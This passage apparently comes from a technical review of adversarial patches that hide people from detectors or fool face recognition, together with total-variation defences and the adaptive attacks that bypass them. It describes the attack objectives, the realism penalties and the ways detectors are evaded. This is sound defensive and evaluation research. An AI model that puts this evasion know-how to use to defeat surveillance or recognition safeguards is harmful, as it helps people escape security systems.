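The researchers trained patches to hide people from YOLOv2, using between 500 and 4,000 groups. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 groups were weak, and larger numbers did not make them stronger. The table gives the detector's average precision, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

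| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.23% |
| 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues | 24.97% |
| Groups formed only after training | 30.64% |
| 4,000 groups, formed during training | 22.23% |
| 3,600 groups, formed during training | 16.28% |

Adding the groups after training did not make a stronger patch than the 2019 one, so they apparently have to be part of the optimisation from the start. The advantage of the 4,000-group patch over the 2019 patch is less certain, because the two superpixel patches have almost the same settings but differ by six points, more than twice that advantage. However, neither superpixel patch uses the non-printability score, and the 2019 method did much worse without it.

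The 4,000-group patch was also stronger than the 2019 patch against six of seven other detectors. In front of a camera, the superpixel patches usually did better at distances of 2 to 9 metres, but the results varied a lot. When people wore the patches and moved around, both the new and old designs often failed.

Superpixels therefore seem to strengthen the attack, at least in digital tests. Bagley and colleagues did not test whether the patterns look realistic, and a mosaic of coloured cells held in front of a person is still conspicuous.

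### A minimum amount of colour variation

A large TV weight can reduce a patch to nearly a single colour, which makes the attack weak. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, discourage this with a minimum for colour variation. If $\mu_p$ is the average brightness of a patch $p$ and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its pixel values, their appearance term is

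$$(\mu_p-0.5)^2+\max(0,\sigma_{\min}-\sigma_p)+\lambda_{\text{smooth}}\|\nabla p\|^2$$

The first part keeps the patch from becoming too dark or too bright to print well. The second penalises colours that vary too little. The third penalises squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is not true total variation.

A blank grey square has no penalty under the first and third parts, but a penalty of $\sigma_{\min}$ under the second. The second part penalises a standard deviation below this minimum, however the colours are arranged. The half-and-half image and the checkerboard from the start of the report both have a standard deviation of 0.5, so both meet any minimum up to that value. The smoothness part favours the half-and-half image. Together, the minimum and the smoothness part favour large areas of contrasting colour.

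The minimum is meant to preserve attack strength, since it does nothing to make the colours look like clothing. The full method also lowers the detector's confidence, shifts its boxes and interferes with the step that removes duplicate boxes. Yan and colleagues compared it with earlier patches, including one designed with an image generator to look natural. The table gives the detectors' mAP.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
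|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 0.89% | 6.19% | 28.40% |
| 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues | 5.66% | 13.39% | 39.41% |
| Natural-looking patch | 12.06% | 19.83% | 42.47% |

These figures come from one team's tests and do not transfer to other papers. For the 2019 patch on YOLOv2, Bagley and colleagues used the same collection of photographs and measured a figure more than four times the one here.

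It is also unclear how much the minimum contributed. Yan and colleagues removed each of the three attack terms in turn, and the attack weakened every time, but they did not remove any part of the appearance term. The results therefore show a strong attack, but not that this kind of smoothness penalty is better than another. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that the patch could look more natural and suggest disguising it as a common pattern.

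### Seams between joined patterns

Smoothness penalties can also be adjusted to remove a specific flaw. In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) leave the objects in a scene untouched and replace the background with an adversarial pattern. To make one pattern work against several detectors, they divide it like a chessboard and train alternate squares on different models, which leaves visible grid lines in the joined pattern.

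Their first smoothness term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which they call total variation. It left the grid lines visible, so they gave it a higher weight near the seams. If $\delta$ is the width of the affected zone and $k$ is the position of the nearest seam, the weight at position $i$ is roughly

$$w_i=\frac{\delta}{|i-k|}$$

within the zone and 1 outside it. At the seam itself, the weight is $\delta$. With a zone of 8 pixels, for example, the weight falls from 8 at a distance of one pixel to 4 at two pixels and 2 at four.

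Lian and colleagues found that this version smoothed only half of the pattern, which they attributed to the direction in which it compares pixels. They therefore added every difference in the opposite direction. But $(a-b)^2$ and $(b-a)^2$ are equal, so the formula as printed only doubles the penalty. The better result in their pictures must come from the larger weight or from a detail of the program that is missing from the formula.

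Adversarial backgrounds trained on the largest YOLOv5 model lowered its mAP from 68.9% to 26.1%, while random noise lowered it only to 59.3%. The adjusted penalty removes an artefact of assembling the pattern, but it does not make the background look like a street or a table. In the physical tests, an LED screen displayed the background behind the objects.

### Learning from real designs

Sharif and colleagues later trained a network to imitate real eyeglasses instead of trying to define an ordinary appearance. Their adversarial generative net has three parts. A generator turns random numbers into a pattern, a discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's patterns from real ones, and a fixed face-recognition network is the target of the attack.

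To collect examples, they searched the web for eyeglasses and downloaded 26,520 images. An automatic filter kept 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background. They transferred the colours and textures to a frame of fixed shape, twice for each image, and adjusted the colours to those their printer could reproduce.

Each update to the generator combines two directions, one that would make the pattern look more real to the discriminator and one that would make the attack stronger:

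$$d=\kappa\,d_{\text{real}}+(1-\kappa)\,d_{\text{fool}}$$

The number $\kappa$ serves the same purpose as a TV weight, and the researchers set it to 0.25. A TV penalty would discourage a tortoiseshell frame with sharp spots, but the first direction can favor one because the discriminator can learn to accept it.

In the study with 301 people, the new patterns did better than the old ones but not as well as real designs:

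| Patterns | Called real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| New method, digital attack | 49% |
| New method, printed attack | 45% |
| 2016 method, printed attack | 34% |
| 2016 method, digital attack | 31% |

The new glasses also fooled networks more often. Three of the researchers wore printed versions in front of a camera to attack four networks. Untargeted attacks succeeded in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. Targeted attacks succeeded in about 70%, compared with 31%.

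Most of the gain in untargeted attacks came from one wearer. For him, the old glasses failed completely against three of the networks and worked in only 36% of frames against the fourth. For the other two wearers, the old glasses averaged about 95% success and the new ones 99%. The gain in targeted attacks was more general, since the new glasses did at least as well as the old ones for every combination of wearer and network. When a targeted attack with the new glasses failed, the researchers sometimes tried again with a different target, using up to four targets in total, which may have favoured the new method.

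Besides using a better measure of realism for the new method, the researchers tracked how the frames moved with the wearer's head and chose the best of 48 patterns from each generator. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the extra strength came from replacing the smoothness penalty. It does show that a method can produce patterns that are both more realistic and stronger than a smooth one.

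By learning from examples, the new method improved the trade-off overall, but patterns made for harder attacks still looked less real. Patterns that also had to evade an attack detector looked real to people 43% of the time, compared with 49% for those that did not. The figure was 52% for patterns made to hide one person and 38% for those made to work for many people.

The study also showed people only flat pictures of the frames, so it did not test whether the glasses would attract attention on a face.

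A simpler way to use examples is to keep a patch close to one chosen picture, as Guesmi and colleagues did with their dog design. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) train a generator with two training terms that do this. One compares the patch with the original picture pixel by pixel, and the other compares a fixed network's responses to the two images. They then use a heat map called Grad-CAM to place the patch over the pixels that most influence a classifier's output.

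A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fooled the DenseNet-121 network 99.71% of the time at the position the map highlighted and 29.46% of the time at a random one. The map did not always highlight the best position. Against another network, ViT-B/32, the patch succeeded only 33.39% of the time at the highlighted position but 98.01% of the time in the centre of the image. Choosing a position for strength can also make the patch less realistic, because even a convincing picture looks out of place if it covers the middle of an unrelated object.

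### Modelling what people notice

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, use a model of human vision to decide where to put a patch and how to change the pixels inside it. Their patch starts as an exact copy of the part of the photograph it covers, so the task is to change that part without anyone noticing.

For each pixel, they calculate how much the values vary among its horizontal neighbours ($s_h$) and among its vertical neighbours ($s_v$). The sensitivity of the pixel is

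$$\text{Sens}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\min(s_h,s_v)}+c}$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a textured area with $s_h=0.16$ and $s_v=0.25$, the sensitivity is about 2.5. On a nearly flat wall where both are 0.0004, it is about 50, so the same change counts twenty times as much. A straight vertical edge has a large $s_h$ but a small $s_v$. Because the formula uses the smaller value, the edge counts as being as sensitive as the wall.

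The program looks for the position where the classifier's attention is high and human sensitivity is low. It then multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's sensitivity and adds the average over the patch as a penalty. It also changes each pixel's red, green and blue values in proportion, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its basic colour.

Like guided smoothing, this method allows larger changes in textured areas. But it penalises the size of each change, while guided smoothing controls how much neighbouring changes differ.

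Dutta and Zhang tried to make four networks classify ImageNet photographs as toasters. Their patches covered 14% of the image and succeeded between 99.1% and 99.6% of the time. The closest competitor was a version of PGD confined to a patch and limited to changes of 16 levels out of 255. It succeeded between 70.5% and 98.8% of the time and changed the image's appearance more, with LPIPS scores of 0.19 to 0.32 compared with 0.06 to 0.23 for Dutta and Zhang's patches. On photographs of faces, their patches were still the least visible, but some conspicuous patches made by other methods were slightly more effective.

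They then showed pairs of original and altered images to 28 people, who all had a background in machine learning and mostly knew about adversarial examples. For each pair, participants could say that the left image, the right image, both or neither had been altered. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs with the new method and 94.5% with the PGD version.

The 4.2% can't be compared with the 47% from the study of warped images, because people in that study had to choose one image from each pair, while here someone who saw no difference could answer that neither image had been altered. The two methods can still be compared fairly with each other, since both were tested with the same question, and the difference between them is very large.

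On ImageNet, the method is strong and much less visible than the competing attacks. Increasing the weight on the sensitivity penalty made the patches harder to see but slightly less successful. Very large weights worsened both visibility and success because the optimisation became unstable.

The patches are also tailored to individual photographs. Dutta and Zhang printed some of the patches, which succeeded 70% of the time on average, but the study of visibility used digital images. A patch that matches one part of a photograph may become visible when the camera or the background moves.

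The sensitivity penalty treats each pixel separately, so single pixels can become unnaturally bright or dark compared with their neighbours. Dutta and Zhang list this as a limitation. Penalising differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, weighted by sensitivity, might correct this without forcing the whole patch to be smooth.

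## Total variation as a defence against adversarial examples

Defenders use total variation for its original purpose, removing noise. They lower the total variation of an image before passing it to the model, hoping to erase the perturbation and keep the large shapes that identify the object. Unlike the noise that total variation was used to remove in 1992, this noise is chosen by an opponent, who can choose noise that the defence doesn't remove.

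### Rebuilding an image from half its pixels

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, combined the TV penalty with randomness. Their program drops each pixel of the input $x$ with probability 0.5, then looks for an image $z$ that is close to the input at the remaining pixels and has low total variation:

$$\min_z\;\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

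The mask $M$ is 1 at the pixels the program keeps and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.03. (The first term is a distance rather than a squared distance, so this weight is not comparable with those in the denoising examples.)

Suppose an attacker has changed a row of pixels from 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5. If the program drops the third pixel, the smoothest replacement is 0.5, which removes the perturbation. If it keeps that pixel, the penalty can only shrink the perturbation. The attacker doesn't know in advance which pixels the program will keep.

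The paper's total variation formula is unusual in that it compares whole neighbouring rows and columns, taking the square root of the sum of squared differences for each pair. A speck that differs by 1 from the pixel above it adds 1 to the penalty if the two rows otherwise match, but only 0.41 if they already differ by 1 somewhere else. The penalty therefore discourages specks most in flat areas. In the example pictures, the cleaning removed almost all of the perturbation from the background but also altered real detail elsewhere.

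Guo and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-50 network, using four attacks: FGSM, a ten-step version of FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They measured each perturbation's magnitude as a fraction of the image's magnitude. At the main setting of 0.06, a pixel with a value of 0.5 typically changes by about 8 levels out of 255.

The attacks succeeded on nearly every uncleaned image. After cleaning, the network classified 30–40% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 76% of unaltered, uncleaned images. Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on cleaned photographs and attacked the retrained version. The table gives its accuracy, along with the accuracy of two other cleaning methods and of a network with adversarial training. The other cleaning methods are cropping, which averages the network's answers over 30 enlarged pieces of the image, and quilting,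 which rebuilds the image from small pieces of unaltered photographs.

| Attack | TV cleaning | Cropping | Quilting | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.29% | 65.41% | 69.66% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 31.37% | 49.52% | 39.55% | 69.15% |
| Ten-step FGSM | 40.99% | 43.89% | 33.22% | 5.07% |
| DeepFool | 44.69% | 44.92% | 34.54% | 1.84% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.41% | 41.06% | 30.51% | 22.23% |

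TV cleaning was the best defence against the Carlini-Wagner attack and the weakest against FGSM. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about ten percentage points. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that it slows the system down, because every input requires its own optimisation.

The comparison with adversarial training gave the cleaning methods an advantage, because the attacks on the adversarially trained network took the whole defence into account, while those on the other networks left out the cleaning step. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their defences assume an attacker who does not know about the cleaning.

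They also tried combining defences against images made for the original network, which is an easier test. Quilting alone gave accuracies of 64–66% with ResNet-50. Averaging its predictions with those from ten TV reconstructions changed these accuracies by less than one percentage point, but raised accuracy on unaltered images from 70.07% to 72.38%.

### Attacks adapted to the cleaning

Guo and colleagues expected TV cleaning to resist informed attackers too, because it is random and hard to differentiate. An attacker needs to know how a small change to the input affects the network's answer, but TV cleaning makes a random choice and solves a minimisation problem before the image reaches the network. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed for their defences to future work.

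Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, built such attacks within months. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ is the network, the attacker needs the slope of $f(g(x))$. Cleaning is supposed to leave an image almost unchanged, so $g(x)\approx x$, and its slope is roughly that of a function that does nothing. The attacker can therefore use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla f\ \text{evaluated at}\ g(x)$$

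The program cleans the current image, computes the network's gradients at the cleaned version, and uses them to update the uncleaned one. Because the cleaning depends on a random choice of pixels, the program averages the gradients over several such choices. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the InceptionV3 network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a random wrong label as the target for each. They first reproduced the earlier results, in which the strongest cleaning methods kept accuracy above 60% at a perturbation size of 0.01. With the adapted attack at the same size, accuracy fell to 0% and every targeted attack succeeded. This size is a sixth of the one in the table above. The paper gives the figure for the strongest of the cleaning methods, without a separate one for total variation, but reports that each method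 could be bypassed. (The text puts the root-mean-square change at 0.05, but the results table has 0.005, which fits a relative size of 0.01 much better.)

The first tests overstated the protection because they used perturbations optimised for a network without cleaning. Some of these failed because they depended on detail that the cleaning destroyed, which did not rule out other small perturbations that could survive it.

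In the 1992 denoising model, fine patterns fade before large shapes, which suggests that perturbations that survive it could be smoother than ordinary ones. On a flat background and at a weight of 0.0075, a single-pixel checkerboard with a contrast of 0.03 disappears, while a 10 by 10 block with the same contrast keeps 95% of its contrast. An attacker who ignores the denoising may choose the checkerboard, but one who includes it in the optimisation will prefer the block. Athalye and colleagues did not report whether their perturbations were smoother than ordinary ones, so this is only a plausible explanation of how those perturbations survived.

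Difficult gradients also hide weaknesses without removing them. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of this, including a single-step attack that does better than a many-step one. Against TV cleaning, single-step FGSM left the network with 31.37% accuracy, compared with 40.99% for the ten-step version. The ten-step attack probably did worse here because its extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to the network without its cleaning step.

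The result applies to attackers who know the defence and the network but not the random choices made for a particular image. The original accuracies still hold against attackers who do not know about the cleaning.

### Finding patches by their roughness

Cleaning a whole image does little against an adversarial patch, because the attacker can make its colours as strong as they like. Some defenders therefore use total variation to find the patch and remove it.

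*Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) describes a method called image resurfacing, which divides the image into blocks and computes the total variation of each. It masks blocks with unusually high total variation and fills them in using the surrounding image.

An example with blocks of 10 by 10 greyscale pixels and an invented threshold of 40 shows what such a detector can miss. Each block has 180 pairs of neighbouring pixels.

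| Block | Total variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random static | About 60 | Removed |
| Gravel, average difference 0.25 | 45 | Removed |
| Half black, half white | 10 | Kept |
| Single bright colour | 0 | Kept |

The detector removes the harmless gravel and keeps the two-tone block, which could be part of a patch made of large shapes. A threshold below 10 would remove the two-tone block, but also every ordinary block with a strong edge across it.

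A patch whose total variation stays below the threshold escapes the defence, and *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* claims protection only above it. The 2023 tests did not include deliberately smoothed patches, so evidence on whether a patch that smooth would still fool the model has to come from related detectors.

The most similar defence is *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), which darkens pixels where brightness changes sharply instead of scoring whole blocks. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that white-box attacks easily broke it once they included the darkening step in their optimisation. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, likewise found it easy to bypass by adding patch smoothness to the attack's objective. They explain that only some patches have sharp changes between pixels. Two other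 detectors were harder to bypass because they look for properties that a patch needs to work, such as unusually strong responses inside the network.

The usual TV penalty does not seem enough to evade detection. The general objective that Zheng and colleagues give for their ordinary patches includes one, yet local gradient smoothing still worked well against those patches. The attacker apparently has to make the patch smoother than printing alone requires.

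In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) measured how much an informed attacker gains. Their detector subtracts a denoised copy of the image from the original and passes the remainder, mostly fine detail, to a small network trained to recognise patches. They expected attackers to respond with smooth patches, but thought these would be weaker because smoothness leaves fewer patterns to choose from.

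They placed patches of 6 by 6 pixels on CIFAR-10 images. When the attacker did not know about the detector, 46.3% of the patches fooled the classifier, but the detector was 98.55% accurate. If that figure refers to the successful patches, fewer than 1% of attempts beat both networks. An attacker who knew about the detector beat both in 32.05% of attempts, using the same kind of approximate gradient as Athalye and colleagues. When patches were tried at 40 positions per image, at least one beat both networks on 87.8% of the images. The detector made each attempt less likely to succeed, but gave little protection against an attacker who could keep trying. It relies on fine detail in general rather than total variation, so the exact rates may not carry over to resurfacing.

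Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differed from conspicuous ones more in their overall visual features than in high-frequency content, where there was little difference. Many detectors had learned to recognise only the conspicuous kind, so smoothness is not the main reason why natural-looking patches get past them. The natural-looking patches were also weaker attacks, as the two designs left average precision above 71% with no defence, while the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues cut it to 33.89%.

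### Comparison with other defences in 2025 and 2026

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) compared TV cleaning with other methods by putting a cleaning step in front of adversarially trained networks. One method, a neural purifier, is a network trained to remove perturbations. The table shows how often two established attacks succeeded, so lower numbers mean better protection.

| Images and attack | No cleaning | TV | JPEG | Neural purifier |
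|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 99.80% | 95.51% | 67.68% | 65.33% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 78.42% | 78.22% | 77.34% | 44.34% |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 98.2% | 88.4% | 63.7% |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack | 94.9% | 91.3% | 94.3% | 72.6% |

The CIFAR-10 rows are for one of the two networks tested on those images. TV cleaning lowered the success rate by less than five points in every row, while the neural purifier lowered it by 22 to 35. JPEG compression, which takes much less computing, did far better than TV cleaning against Carlini-Wagner.

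These results are much worse for total variation than the original ones, and the choice of networks may be part of the reason. Arvinte and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to high-frequency detail. Perturbations that fool such a network may therefore contain less of the fine noise that TV cleaning removes, so the cleaning might help an ordinary network more.

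The neural purifier's advantage did not hold against every attack either. Nafi and colleagues combined ten older attacks into one that succeeded more than 99% of the time against the same CIFAR-10 network with every cleaning method, although they had not designed it to get past any of them.

Zheng and colleagues compared nine methods for detecting and removing adversarial patches on 11 object detectors. The table gives the average precision for detecting people after each defence, so here higher numbers are better. The lowest result is for the worst combination of patch and detector.

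| Defence | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | Not given |
| Local gradient smoothing (2018) | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| NAPGuard (2024) | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| PAD (2024) | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NutNet (2024) | 76.53% | 55.79% |

Local gradient smoothing came fourth, averaging only five points below the best method, but its worst result was much lower. These figures are for attackers who had not adapted to the defence.

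Several evaluations from 2026 leave out TV cleaning. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) follows the approach of Guo and colleagues but tests blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, reducing the number of brightness levels, resizing, and blurring followed by JPEG. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compares simple transformations with diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to the image and then remove it with a denoising model. The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the model fills in plausible detail where total variation would leave a flat area.

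Diffusion purifiers keep some accuracy even under adapted attacks. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists one with 92.5% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 42.2% under attack. The attack used approximate gradients and averaged over randomness, as Athalye and colleagues did. No recent test applies the same attack to TV cleaning, so the nearest comparison is the 0% accuracy from 2018, which was measured on different images and a different network.

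Some of that remaining accuracy may reflect the computing time the attack needs. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on diffusion purifiers that took two days on two high-end graphics cards. Another attempt used about 2,000 hours of computing before the researchers gave up on further experiments. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack slower does not make a defence more robust.
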